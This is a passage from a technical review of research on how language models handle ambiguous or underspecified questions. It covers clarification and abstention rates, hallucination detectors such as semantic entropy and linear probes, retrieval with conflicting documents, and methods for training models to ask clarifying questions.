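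A broader comparison supports this finding. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared paired reasoning and non-reasoning versions from six model families. The questions came from AbstentionBench and from QuestBench, a set of school maths problems with one necessary quantity removed. The reasoning models were worse at abstaining than at answering, even when told that information might be missing. On average, the non-reasoning versions were better at abstaining than at answering. The reasoning models usually identified the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning, then continued reasoning.

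Tsvilodub and colleagues also gave 24 of the questions to people and analysed the responses of 83 participants. These people recognised unanswerable questions more often than chance, though less reliably than answerable ones, and all the reasoning models were worse than the participants at abstaining. The comparison somewhat favours the participants, because they had seen examples and had to choose between "answerable" and "not definitively answerable", while the models wrote free replies.

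More reasoning does not seem to help newer models either. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), a test using 6,069 pairs of images and robot instructions, found that higher reasoning effort made the GPT-5.4 models abstain less.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* that GPT-5.4-mini sought very few clarifications on ambiguous questions when its reasoning effort was set above "low".

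### Results for newer models

Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, tested more recent models on requests people had sent to a commercial assistant. They took 250 complete requests and made two vaguer versions of each. For example, one request was to summarise an article in five bullet points about its economic implications. The first vaguer version left out the word "summarise", and the second kept only "Help me work on this article".

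GPT-5.4 asked a clarifying question before answering 10.8% of the vaguest requests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so for 8.4%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro for 3.6%. GPT-5.4 also asked for clarification on only 5.1% of the ambiguous questions in AmbigQA, so Su and Cardie's main result is not limited to old models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released stronger models, which may behave differently.

### Why clarification rates differ so much

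The rates in these studies run from under 1% to 82%:

| Study | What was unclear | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Su and Cardie, ten models | Search questions with several readings | A clarifying question | 0.2% to 4.9% |
| Zhang and colleagues, three leading models | Requests reduced to a topic | A question before any answer | 3.6% to 10.8% |
| Sadi and colleagues, five models | Questions with their main referent removed | Asking or declining | 33.7% |
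| Kirichenko and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | Questions with unclear intent | Any abstention, including answers to every reading | 82% |

The results differ partly because the scoring in the last row counts several kinds of reply that the scoring in the first does not. The questions also differ in how easily a model can answer them without clarification. "Of which tribe was this chief?" can't be answered without knowing which chief is meant, while "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" has two answers, one of which a model may rate as much more likely. Kirichenko and colleagues left out a set of questions with unstated dates because such questions usually have more than one answer and abstaining is not clearly the best response. Their unclear questions include meaningless strings of words, such as "doable computer circle forest".

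The requests Zhang and colleagues studied fall in between. A user who asks for a laptop recommendation without giving a budget has left out something important, but a model can still reply with general advice. This may be why models rarely asked for clarification.

To test this explanation, researchers would need to keep the scoring the same and vary how strongly one reading dominates. They could ask some questions about names shared by two equally famous people, and others about names shared by one famous person and one obscure one.

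### Failing to notice or failing to act

Models rarely ask about unclear questions, perhaps because they cannot tell which questions are unclear. Or they may be able to tell but answer anyway because training rewards answering. Su and Cardie argue for this second explanation, and the scoring rules discussed earlier would also lead us to expect it. Su and Cardie's experiment did not vary the rewards, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

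In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined the reasoning of two models on questions that lacked a necessary premise. They used a language model to judge whether the reasoning mentioned the missing premise and whether the final answer was an abstention.

| | DeepSeek-R1 Distill 14B | Qwen3-30B Thinking |
|---|---|---|
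| Mentioned the gap and abstained | 18.6% | 21.1% |
| Mentioned the gap but answered | 26.7% | 31.8% |
| Did not mention the gap | 54.7% | 47.1% |

When the models answered but should have abstained, they did not mention the gap in 60% to 67% of cases. In the rest, they mentioned it but answered anyway. This split assumes that every abstention followed a mention of the gap, as it did in all 200 abstentions that annotators checked.

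But a model that does not mention missing information might still notice it if told to look. Gu and colleagues told models to check for it before answering, and Zhang and colleagues encouraged a model to ask for clarification. Such instructions should increase abstention only on unclear questions if models can already tell them from clear ones, and on both kinds if they cannot.

| Model and type of question | Abstained or asked: unclear questions | Abstained or asked: clear questions |
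|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 14B, missing premises | 19% → 53% | 0% → 0.4% |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking, missing premises | 21% → 66% | 0% → 1.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, vague requests | 2% → 38% to 47% | 2% → 43% |

When questions had missing premises, the instruction brought out an ability that the models already had, which supports the view that they were answering out of habit. But in the test of vague requests, the prompted Qwen3.5-27B asked about complete requests roughly as often as incomplete ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude from the overall rise in questions that the ability to ask is "suppressed rather than absent". That may be true of asking in general, but the questions about complete requests suggest that the model could not tell when to ask.

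The difference makes sense, because a calculation can't be completed without a missing premise, whereas whether a request is too vague depends on what the user wants. AmbigQA's questions seem closer to vague requests, because Su and Cardie's models were poor at separating them from clear questions. After further training, Qwen3.5-27B asked about most vague requests and few complete ones, but such training could teach a model to recognise vagueness as well as reward it for asking.

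Researchers could get better evidence by testing the same model before and after a stage of training, both on labelling questions as clear or ambiguous and on answering them. If the model labels questions as accurately as before but asks for clarification less often, the training has suppressed the asking but not the ability to recognise unclear questions. The comparisons of reasoning models with their counterparts recorded whether each model abstained, but not whether it could label an unclear question when asked. Researchers could also check whether a model asks mainly about the questions it labels ambiguous. Claude Haiku's rates give little sign of this, since it asked about clear questions slightly more often than about ambiguous ones.

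### The case for answering without asking

A low clarification rate is not always a fault. Every question takes the user's time, and *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of programming tasks, found that extra questions can waste effort without improving the result. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues argue that a model should ask only if the expected benefit of asking, minus the burden on the user, is greater than the expected benefit of answering at once. They point out that answering can also draw out information, because a user who sees a wrong answer can correct it.

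A simplified version of their argument shows when each choice is better. Let p be the chance that the likeliest reading is the intended one, c the cost of one extra exchange, m the chance that the user notices a misreading, and h the harm from one that goes unnoticed. Asking first always costs c. Answering first costs, on average,

(1 − p) × [m × c + (1 − m) × h]

A user might ask what the most common rock in the Earth's crust is, with a 60% chance of meaning the continental crust. Asking which crust they mean has a penalty of c, for the extra exchange. If the user always notices a misreading, answering first has an expected penalty of 0.4c, less than half that of asking. But if the user notices only half the time and an unnoticed error is ten times as bad as an extra exchange, the expected penalty rises to 0.4 × (0.5c + 5c) = 2.2c, so asking is better. If the likeliest reading had a 95%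 chance of being right, the penalty would fall to about 0.28c and answering first would be better again.

The argument therefore depends heavily on whether users notice that a model has misread their question. In the version of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' experiment that allowed corrections, a language model played the user and corrected answers that missed the intended meaning. Real users often lack the knowledge to do this, and the models in Sadi and colleagues' experiment rarely stated what they had assumed. Stating the assumption, as in "In the continental crust, it is granite", adds only a few words and makes a misreading easy to spot.

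A model can also cover several readings at once. Under the rule in *A Small Model Asks Better* (2026), the model answers each reading if there are two or three, lists them without answers if there are roughly four to eight, and asks an open question if there are more. This approach would suit the *Jungle Book* question, which needs only two names, but not the owner's question about how much prednisone to give a dog of unstated weight. No single weight is likely enough to assume, and a wrong dose could do harm, so the model should ask.

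## Tests of hallucination detectors on long and ambiguous answers

Models rarely respond to an unclear question with a clarifying one, and hedges in their answers are a weak sign of error. Researchers have therefore built hallucination detectors, programs that score all or part of an answer and are designed to score false statements higher than true ones. Most detectors use the model's token probabilities, the agreement between its repeated answers to the same question, or its internal activity.

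### Token probabilities

A detector can read the probabilities that a model computes as it writes. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, tested two measures of this kind. The perplexity of a token is 1 divided by its probability, so a token with a probability of 50% has a perplexity of 2, and one with a probability of 1% has a perplexity of 100. Token entropy is

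−Σ_v p(v) log p(v)

where p(v) is the probability of each possible next token v. It is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens.

Both measures take little compute, but they mix uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about wording. A model might put nearly all its probability on answers that say Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, but split that probability between answers that start with "Warsaw", "In" or "Curie".

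### Agreement between repeated answers

SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales introduced in 2023, samples several more answers to the same prompt and checks whether they support each sentence of the original answer. The rationale is that answers should agree on facts the model has learned and vary on details it has hallucinated.

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in the same year, gives the variation a number:

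1. The model answers the same question several times, often ten.
2. A second model compares the answers in pairs and puts two in the same cluster if each implies the other. "Warsaw" and "Curie was born in Warsaw" go together.
3. A program takes the share of answers in each cluster c as its probability, p(c).
4. The program computes H = −Σ_c p(c) log₂ p(c).

Ten answers with the same meaning give 0 bits of entropy, an even split between two meanings gives 1 bit, and ten different meanings give about 3.3 bits.

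A model's answers to the same question can agree with each other and still be false. *Position*, a 2026 paper, argues that detectors that rely on agreement measure whether a model is consistent with itself, so they miss errors that it repeats every time.

### Probes

For each token, a model computes long lists of numbers that later steps use to choose the next token. A linear probe takes one of these lists, h, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

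p = σ(w·h + b)

The function σ converts the total into the probability that the token belongs to a false statement. Researchers set the weights w and the constant b by training the probe on text in which the false parts are already marked. Obeso and colleagues also trained "LoRA probes", which make small adjustments to the model itself.

A linear probe doesn't need the model to generate extra answers, so it can flag a false detail as the model writes it. However, it needs labelled training data and access to the model's internal activity, which companies rarely give outsiders.

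### How to score a detector

The usual measure of a detector is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen false answer a higher score than a randomly chosen true one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. Suppose a detector gives two false answers scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three true answers scores of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The false answer scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. The hedges in Sadi and colleagues' experiment had an AUROC of 0.56.

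Some studies use the prediction rejection ratio (PRR) instead. It measures how much accuracy improves as a system withholds its most doubtful answers. The score is 0 if answers are withheld at random and 1 if all the wrong ones are withheld first.

### Two teams or two guesses

Suppose a model answers "When did the Giants last reach the playoffs?" ten times. Five answers give the year for the football team and five give a different year for the baseball team, and all ten are correct. The semantic entropy is 1 bit. Now suppose the question names the baseball team, but the model doesn't know the year and splits its ten answers evenly between two guesses. The semantic entropy is still 1 bit, but at least half of the answers are now false.

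To separate the cases, let A be the answer and R the reading of the question. Then

H(A) = H(A|R) + I(A;R)

H(A) is the total entropy. H(A|R) is the average entropy that remains once the reading is fixed, and the mutual information I(A;R) is the part that comes from not knowing the reading. The table adds two cases.

| What the model does | Total entropy | Remaining once the reading is fixed | Due to the reading |
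|---|---|---|---|
| Splits evenly between the teams and knows both years | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| Answers a clear question with two equally likely guesses | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Splits evenly between the teams, knows one year and makes two equally likely guesses at the other | 1.5 bits | 0.5 bits | 1 bit |
| Always assumes the football team and knows its year | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model should ask which team the user means if most of the entropy comes from ambiguity in the question, but look up the fact or abstain if most of the entropy remains after the interpretation is fixed.

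The last row shows a weakness of measuring the split from the model's ordinary answers. The question is still ambiguous, but the model always picks the same team, so its answers don't reveal the ambiguity. A detector can avoid this by writing out the readings, putting each one to the model separately and comparing the answers. If it gives both teams equal weight, I(A;R) is 1 bit even for this model. Tang and colleagues describe one such method, developed by Hou and colleagues in 2024, which generates several clarifications of a question and combines the answers.

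A question can have several correct answers even when its reading is fixed. "Name a player on the Giants baseball team" is clear, but a model that knows the whole team could give a different correct answer each time. The entropy of its answers given the reading, H(A|R), would then be high even though the model knows the team.

### Questions with several right answers

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, studied this kind of variation, which no clarification can remove. They compare the model's distribution of answers, p, with a "true" distribution, p*, and split the total uncertainty into two parts:

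total = H(p*) + KL(p*‖p)

H(p*) measures the variety among the right answers. KL(p*‖p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's distribution p is from the true distribution p*, and Tomov and colleagues treat it as the model's lack of knowledge.

Entropy is provably a useful warning when a question has one right answer. If a model splits its probability evenly between two answers, the right one can have at most half, so the model's distribution p must diverge from the true distribution by at least 1 bit. This guarantee does not hold when a question can have several right answers. The same even split matches the true distribution perfectly if both answers are right and equally common, but poorly if only one is right, and no score computed from p alone can distinguish these cases.

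To test detectors, Tomov and colleagues needed a true distribution over the answers to each question, so they counted how often each right answer appears with the question's keywords in Wikipedia. For "What is the name of one princess in Frozen?", they found 188 mentions of Elsa and 91 of Anna, which gives probabilities of 67% and 33%. They did this for 468 questions from MAQA, a dataset of questions with several answers, and 2,553 from AmbigQA. They took questions with one answer from TriviaQA.

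The tests covered six models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B, each with and without post-training. The scores below are the chance that a detector correctly ranks two questions by the model's divergence from the true distribution, so 0.5 is again equivalent to random guessing.

| Detector | One right answer (TriviaQA) | Several right answers (MAQA) | Several right answers (AmbigQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
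| Probability of the likeliest answer | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Non-linear probe | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

Every method did much worse when questions had several right answers, and the gap was wider for larger models. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the score for semantic entropy rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA. Tomov and colleagues suggest that a small model's varied answers are more often guesses, whereas a large model's may reflect several facts it has learned. They conclude that developers should train models to represent their uncertainty, because methods applied after training can't recover it reliably.

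However, the divergence does not measure whether answers are false. A model that always answers "Elsa" is right every time, but it never mentions Anna, so its distribution is far from Wikipedia's. Tomov and colleagues' formula gives it about the same divergence as a model that gets a single-answer question right only 42% of the time. The near-random scores therefore show that detectors do not track this divergence, but they are weaker evidence that detectors miss hallucinations.

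*MAQA* (Yang, Yoo and Lee, 2025), which introduced the dataset, reported a more favourable result. According to Staliūnaitė and colleagues, it found that some measures performed much worse on questions with several right answers, but entropy and consistency did not. The two studies set different tasks, since Yang and colleagues asked models to list all the right answers at once.

### When the question leaves out its subject

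*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tests detectors against the correctness of individual answers and separates questions with several right answers from questions that need clarification. Its researchers wrote 539 sets of three related questions. In each set, one question has a single right answer. Another, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War," accepts any of several answers. The third removes a detail from the single-answer question so that no reading is more defensible than the others. People checked every question.

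The researchers then tested 16 detectors on five models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B. These are average PRR scores:

| Detector | One right answer | Several right answers | Mix of clear and unclear questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.42 |

The average score of every detector fell, but semantic entropy still scored well above zero, the score for withholding answers at random. So semantic entropy can still help detect wrong answers when a question has several right ones, though it works less well.

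The two kinds of question caused opposite errors. If four answers are equally good, a model that has learned them all may give each a probability of 25%, and a detector wrongly treats that spread as a sign that the model hasn't learned the answer. When a question lacked its subject, the models usually picked one reading and kept to it, and their uncertainty scores were lower than for wrong answers to clear questions, as in the last row of the Giants table. Detectors also performed worse on both kinds of question in a smaller test of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, which used only detectors that don't need token probabilities.

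For the unclear questions, the researchers counted every direct answer as an error, even if it was correct, because the model should have asked for clarification. The last column therefore partly measures how well a detector identifies questions that need clarifying, rather than false answers.

### Adding a measure of ambiguity

If detectors confuse ambiguity with ignorance, identifying ambiguous questions for them might help. Staliūnaitė and colleagues tried this by training one program to predict ambiguity and another to combine that prediction with the usual uncertainty scores. They counted an answer as correct if it matched any listed answer, so a true answer to an unintended reading did not count as an error.

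One test question asked how many levels *Pac-Man* has. Both 256 (the total) and 21 (the number before the difficulty stops rising) are valid answers. A detector based on semantic entropy alone gave the model's answer a 74% chance of being wrong. Adding the ambiguity prediction reduced that estimate to almost zero.

For Qwen3-14B, adding predicted ambiguity raised the PRR of semantic entropy from 0.42 to 0.51 on AmbigQA and from 0.64 to 0.76 on TriviaQA. When the researchers used the datasets' own ambiguity labels instead, the scores were 0.47 and 0.67. The researchers suggest that a graded prediction is more useful than a yes-or-no label. The prediction may also contain other information about errors. One weak detector improved from 0.20 to 0.57 on TriviaQA with predicted ambiguity, but did not improve with the labels. When the system already had all six uncertainty measures, the gains were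 at most 0.03 on either dataset. For these two datasets, the researchers chose their settings using the same questions on which they report results, which may inflate the scores.

Ambiguity was hard to detect from the variation in answers. On AmbigQA, semantic entropy separated ambiguous from clear questions with an AUROC of only 0.54 for Llama 3.1 8B, while measures based on the model's internal activity reached 0.71 to 0.73. This suggests that the internal activity contains some information about ambiguity that the answers do not. On TriviaQA, where a language model had supplied the labels, internal activity did no better than semantic entropy.

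### Estimating which readings a model can answer

Tang and colleagues (October 2026) use clarifications to estimate how many readings of a question a particular model can answer. Their method, CircleClar, needs only the model's replies:

1. Ask the model several times to list all plausible answers to the question.
2. For each answer, ask the model to rewrite the question so that this answer is the only correct one.
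3. Put each rewritten question to the model several times, and keep the answer only if the model reliably returns to it.

For the question about the snake in *The Jungle Book*, the model might list Sterling Holloway, Scarlett Johansson and a third, mistaken name. It would then write one question about the 1967 film, one about the 2016 film and one to fit the mistaken name. If the model's answers to the third question vary, CircleClar discards the mistaken name.

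This is similar to splitting the entropy. The repeated answers to each rewritten question show how much the answers still vary once the interpretation is fixed, and the number of answers kept shows how many interpretations the model can answer.

Tang and colleagues tested CircleClar with two Qwen3 models, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5, on 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, the set of 100 they had checked more carefully, and 96 ambiguous database requests. They compared its answers with the listed answers that each model could reliably give when the reading was spelled out. CircleClar matched these best in seven of the twelve combinations of model and dataset. Its advantage was smaller for the larger models, which did well when asked once for every plausible answer.

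The number of surviving answers was also the best overall measure of whether a model could answer more than one reading of a question. Most of the other measures performed close to random guessing, but they were designed mainly to detect ambiguity in the question itself.

Tang and colleagues propose that a model abstain if no answers pass the check, answer if one does, and ask for clarification if two or more do. Under this rule, a model that knows only one reading of the question would answer even if the user meant another. The researchers acknowledge that a false answer can also pass the check, because a model may give the same wrong answer every time.

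### Finding false details in long answers

Claim-level scoring can find false details in a long answer, but it requires searches and extra model calls for every claim. Obeso and colleagues wanted a detector that could work while the model was still writing.

The researchers first built LongFact++, a set of more than 20,000 prompts that ask for detailed answers about specialised topics, famous people, legal cases and research with references. After a model answered them, Claude Sonnet 4 picked out names, dates, places, quantities and citations, searched the web for each one, and labelled it "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information". The researchers counted details with either of the last two labels as hallucinations, so a true but obscure detail could count as one.

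In one check of the labels, a person independently examined 50 details and agreed with Claude on 84% of them. In another, researchers planted 904 errors in rewritten Wikipedia passages. Claude caught 81% of these errors but wrongly flagged 16% of the details it picked out from the unaltered text.

For the main experiments, they trained the probes on about 25,000 labelled answers. To apply semantic entropy to a long answer, they cut the text just before each detail, had the model continue it ten times and measured how much the continuations varied in meaning. These are the AUROC scores for Llama 3.3 70B:

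| Detector | Short trivia answers | Long answers, LongFact++ | Long medical answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token perplexity | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Token entropy | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Linear probe | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| LoRA probe | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.91 |

The probes did best on all three tests, including the medical answers, which were not in their training data. Part of the gap between short and long answers comes from the choice of trivia questions. The researchers kept only questions that the model had answered correctly in all five attempts or in none, which removed many borderline cases.

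Semantic entropy probably also works less well on long answers because a long text can continue truthfully in many ways. After "Marie Curie was born in", a model might write "Warsaw", "1867" or "Poland". All three are true, but they have different meanings and so fall into different clusters. Each step of a long answer thus resembles a question with several right answers, and *Why Don't You Know?* found inflated uncertainty on such questions.

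The test on long answers may overstate the probes' lead. Claude labelled both the test answers and the probes' training data, so the probes could score higher by reproducing Claude's mistakes. This can't explain their whole lead, since they also did best on the trivia questions, which had known answers.

Linear probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones. When probes trained on long answers were tested on short ones, they scored less than 0.05 below probes trained on short answers.

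A detector with an AUROC of 0.93 still makes many mistakes. On LongFact++, the LoRA probe caught 78% of false details at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of true ones. At those rates, in an answer with 100 details, ten of them false, the probe would flag about eight false details and nine true ones, so more than half of its warnings would be wrong.

Obeso and colleagues also used a probe to stop Llama 3.3 70B whenever it seemed about to give a false answer to a SimpleQA question. The share of its answers that were wrong (selective risk) fell from 72% to 50%, but the share of questions it answered (coverage) fell from 76% to 19%. The model answered 21% of all questions correctly without the probe and about 10% with it, so the probe blocked more than half of its correct answers.

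### Which falsehoods the probes cover

The labels mainly cover invented or incorrect details about the world, such as a wrong date or a nonexistent journal article. They are less suited to false links between real things, such as naming the wrong university for a real senator. Claude was told to judge each detail in context and sometimes marked a longer phrase, so the labels include some of these errors.

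The labels do not target mistakes in reasoning or conflicts with a supplied document. The LoRA probe still detected wrong answers to maths problems with an AUROC of 0.87, so it may have learned a broader sign of error.

The study did not test ambiguous questions. A probe that works as intended should not flag an accurate description of the wrong person, because the text may contain no false statements. Detecting that failure requires a method that accounts for other readings of the question.

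### Using one model to check another

Developers often use a second model to check the first. This works best if the models make different mistakes. Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Imagination*, tested whether they do by having 13 models from 2023 and 2024 write multiple-choice questions about concepts that do not exist. For a question about which particles take part in the "Peterson interaction", the model that wrote it marked "neutrino and neutron" as correct. Each question was then answered by the model that wrote it and by other models.

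With four options, random guessing would match the chosen answer 25% of the time. The models matched it on 54% of the questions they answered. The figure rose to 86% when the question writer had first written a paragraph about the invented concept, even though the answering model never saw it.

Some of this agreement came from clues in the questions. For most models, the chosen answer to a question based on a paragraph was the longest option more than half the time. The researchers tried 340 of the questions themselves and matched the chosen answer on 35% of the direct questions and 55% of the questions based on paragraphs. The models did much better, so these clues alone are unlikely to explain the result. Models also agreed when they had to write an answer without seeing any options.

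Agreement between two models is weaker evidence that an answer is correct when the models make the same errors. Suppose one model is wrong 20% of the time, and a second model agrees with 95% of its right answers. About 1% of the answers they agree on are false if the second model repeats 5% of the first model's wrong answers, but about 12% are false if it repeats half of them.

Every question in the experiment was about something invented, so the results do not show how often models share errors about real subjects. In Tomov and colleagues' test, disagreement among three models was a good warning of errors on trivia questions with one right answer, scoring 0.85 to 0.87. A second model can still catch many ordinary errors, but it may be less reliable when a question mentions something plausible but invented.

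Models also have trouble checking their own long answers. When Obeso and colleagues asked two Llama models whether a sentence from their own answers contained a hallucination, the AUROC was 0.81 to 0.89 for short answers but only 0.58 to 0.68 for long ones. A checker that searches the web has outside evidence, so it should be less likely to repeat an invention it shares with the model that wrote the answer. The wording of the check also matters, as Zhou and colleagues found that models were better at recognising an invented concept when asked directly whether it was fictional than when answering a multiple-choice question about it.

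## Tests of remedies: retrieval, clarifying questions, rewriting and abstention

A detector can flag a doubtful answer but cannot correct it. To improve the response, developers can give the model documents, train it to ask a clarifying question, reword the user's question, have the model answer several interpretations at once, or let it abstain. The right choice depends on whether the model lacks a fact or can't tell what the question means.

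### Retrieval

Retrieval means fetching documents and giving them to the model along with the question. It can supply missing knowledge, and in the HalluHard tests web search greatly reduced the share of claims with a faulty reference. But when a question about Michael Jordan could refer to more than one person, the documents can't show which one the user means.

Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, built RAMDocs, a test in which retrieved documents can conflict because the question is ambiguous or because a document is false. In one example, the question is when Michael Jordan was born. One document gives 1963, for the basketball player, and another gives 1956, for a professor of the same name. A third gives 1998, which is false. A good reply would report 1963 and 1956, say which man each date belongs to, and ignore 1998.

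RAMDocs has 500 questions, with an average of 2.2 right answers and 5.5 documents each. About 1.7 of those documents are false or irrelevant. The researchers made the false documents by replacing the right answer in real documents with a plausible wrong one. A reply passes only if it contains every right answer and none of the planted wrong ones.

| Model | Without documents | With all the documents |
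|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.8% | 32.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 4.2% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.5% | 25.0% |

Models tended to give only one answer, which fails this test whenever there are two right ones, so the low scores without documents do not mean that nearly every reply was false. Documents helped partly because pages about two people with the same name show that the question is ambiguous. Even with documents, every model failed at least two thirds of the questions.

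Retrieval can also bias a model towards the interpretation of a question that has more supporting documents. Wang and colleagues took 200 questions with two right answers, kept one supporting document for one answer, and increased the number supporting the other from one to three. Llama's performance fell by up to 8%, although every document was true and relevant. A user asking about Michael Jordan the professor could therefore get a worse answer when the search returns more pages about the basketball player.

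False documents hurt performance more, and adding as many as three of them lowered Llama's performance by 46%. On FaithEval, a test in which each question has one right answer but some documents contradict it, GPT-4o-mini scored 31% without documents and 21% with them. Retrieval can also make models less likely to ask what the user meant, as Su and Cardie found with Wikipedia passages.

### Choosing which questions to clarify

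Asking the user supplies the missing intent, but it takes the user's time, so a system needs some way to choose when to ask. Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Clarify When Necessary*, proposed a method called Intent-Sim:

1. The model writes a clarifying question.
2. The same model plays the user and replies to it ten times.
3. A second model groups replies that have the same meaning.
4. A program computes the entropy of the groups, and the system asks about the questions with the highest entropy.

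Intent-Sim is meant to measure uncertainty about the question separately from uncertainty about the facts. It groups the users' possible intentions, whereas semantic entropy groups the model's answers. For "How many Grammy Awards does Whitney Houston have?", the model generated a clarifying question about whether the user meant awards won or nominations. Awards won was the answer in 80% of the simulated replies and nominations in 20%, for an entropy of about 0.72 bits.

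Zhang and Choi tested the method on AmbigQA with GPT-3 and two Llama 2 chat models, letting each system ask for clarification on 10%, 20% or 30% of the questions. GPT-3.5, which was given the possible readings of each question, wrote both the clarifying questions and the users' replies, so the results depend on the assumption that every clarifying question is well aimed.

With GPT-3, clarifying the 30% of questions that Intent-Sim ranked highest achieved 49% of the gain from clarifying every question, compared with about 30% for a random selection of the same size. The reported scores imply roughly eight extra right answers per 100 clarifying questions, compared with five for random selection. Ordinary semantic entropy did equally well with GPT-3, however. With the smaller Llama 2 model, Intent-Sim achieved only 26% of the gain, slightly worse than random selection.

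Clarifying a question also can't give a model facts it lacks. On ambiguous questions, clarification raised GPT-3's accuracy from 51.8% to 61.8%, so the model still got 38% wrong even when told what the user meant. Those figures weight each reading by how often people intend it. When Zhang and Choi weighted all readings equally, accuracy rose from 22.7% to 40.8%, so asking helps most when a user means something unusual.

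### Judging a question by the answer it leads to

Models rarely ask clarifying questions, possibly in part because of how people rate their replies during post-training. A rater who sees only one reply may prefer a full answer over a clarifying question, which leaves the request unfinished. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, instead scored each reply by what happened next in a simulated conversation.

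Suppose two users ask who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*, one meaning the 1967 film and the other the 2016 film. The direct answer "Scarlett Johansson" satisfies one of them and scores 50%. The question "Which film do you mean?" scores 100% if the model gives each user the right name after they reply. If the model knows only one of the names, asking also scores 50%, and the direct answer is preferred because it saves the user time. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the higher-scoring reply.

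The researchers trained three small models this way and tested them on 1,960 questions from AmbigQA. They scored the results by F1, which here measures how well a model's answers match the set of answers that different users expected. The last two columns show the gain over a model that never asks, divided by the average number of clarifying questions per user question.

| Model | Never asks | Always asks | Chooses when to ask | Gain per question, always asking | Gain per question, choosing |
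|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 21.1 | 32.8 | 24.3 (asks 56% of the time) | 11.7 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 24.8 | 36.5 | 29.1 (57%) | 11.7 | 7.5 |
| Gemma 7B | 21.1 | 33.9 | 24.6 (61%) | 12.8 | 5.7 |

Models that chose when to ask gained only about half as much per question as models that always asked. They should have gained more, because they could skip the cases where asking is pointless. Their questions may have been worse, because they were trained differently. They were also poor at choosing when to ask. The Llama 2 model's decisions matched human labels of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for asking at random equally often.

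The size of the gains is also suspicious, because asking clarifying questions helped almost as much when the original question was clear. Llama 3's score rose from 31.2 to 42.9 on clear questions and from 19.2 to 31.7 on ambiguous ones. Zhang, Knox and Choi conclude that clarifying questions can help a model find the right answer even when nothing is ambiguous. But GPT-4 played the user and could see the expected answer. The researchers threw out replies that contained it, but the remaining replies could still hint at it, much as rewrites could when the rewriting model knew the reference answer. Real users usually don't know the answer, so they would give fewer hints.

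A fairer comparison is with models that also always asked a clarifying question and had the same simulated user, but were trained with a standard model of how people rate single replies. Zhang, Knox and Choi's method scored 4.4 to 5.6 points higher than these models, which suggests that judging questions by their results teaches a model to ask better ones.

### Rewarding useful questions and penalising unnecessary ones

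More recent work uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different replies and an algorithm makes the rewarded ones more likely. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with rewards for giving an accurate final answer, for asking clarifying questions in the right cases, and for asking questions that produce useful replies.

To measure usefulness, a frozen copy of the model estimates the probability of the right answer y with and without the user's reply:

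gain = log P(y | conversation with the reply) − log P(y | conversation without the reply)

If the reply raises the probability from 20% to 80%, the gain is log 4, or about 1.4 using natural logarithms. A reply that repeats the original question gains almost nothing. A separate reward covers whether the model asks in the right cases. The model gets 0.3 points for asking about an ambiguous question, and loses 0.3 for failing to ask about one or for asking about a clear one.

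One test question was about "the operating loss carryforward amount" (past losses that a company can set against future tax) in a table covering two years. An untrained model asked, "Could you provide more context?" The simulated user replied that the question was about the operating loss carryforward, and the model gave a wrong figure. The trained model asked which period the user meant, was told 2019, and answered correctly.

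These are the results for the 7B model on 1,952 financial questions of this kind:

| Version | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions | F1 of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, told that it may ask | 32.9% | 41.0% | 48.1% |
| Rewarded only for the final answer | 8.7% | 3.5% | 68.3% |
| Also rewarded for useful replies | 17.1% | 3.6% | 73.6% |
| Also rewarded for asking in the right cases | 76.3% | 16.7% | 74.4% |
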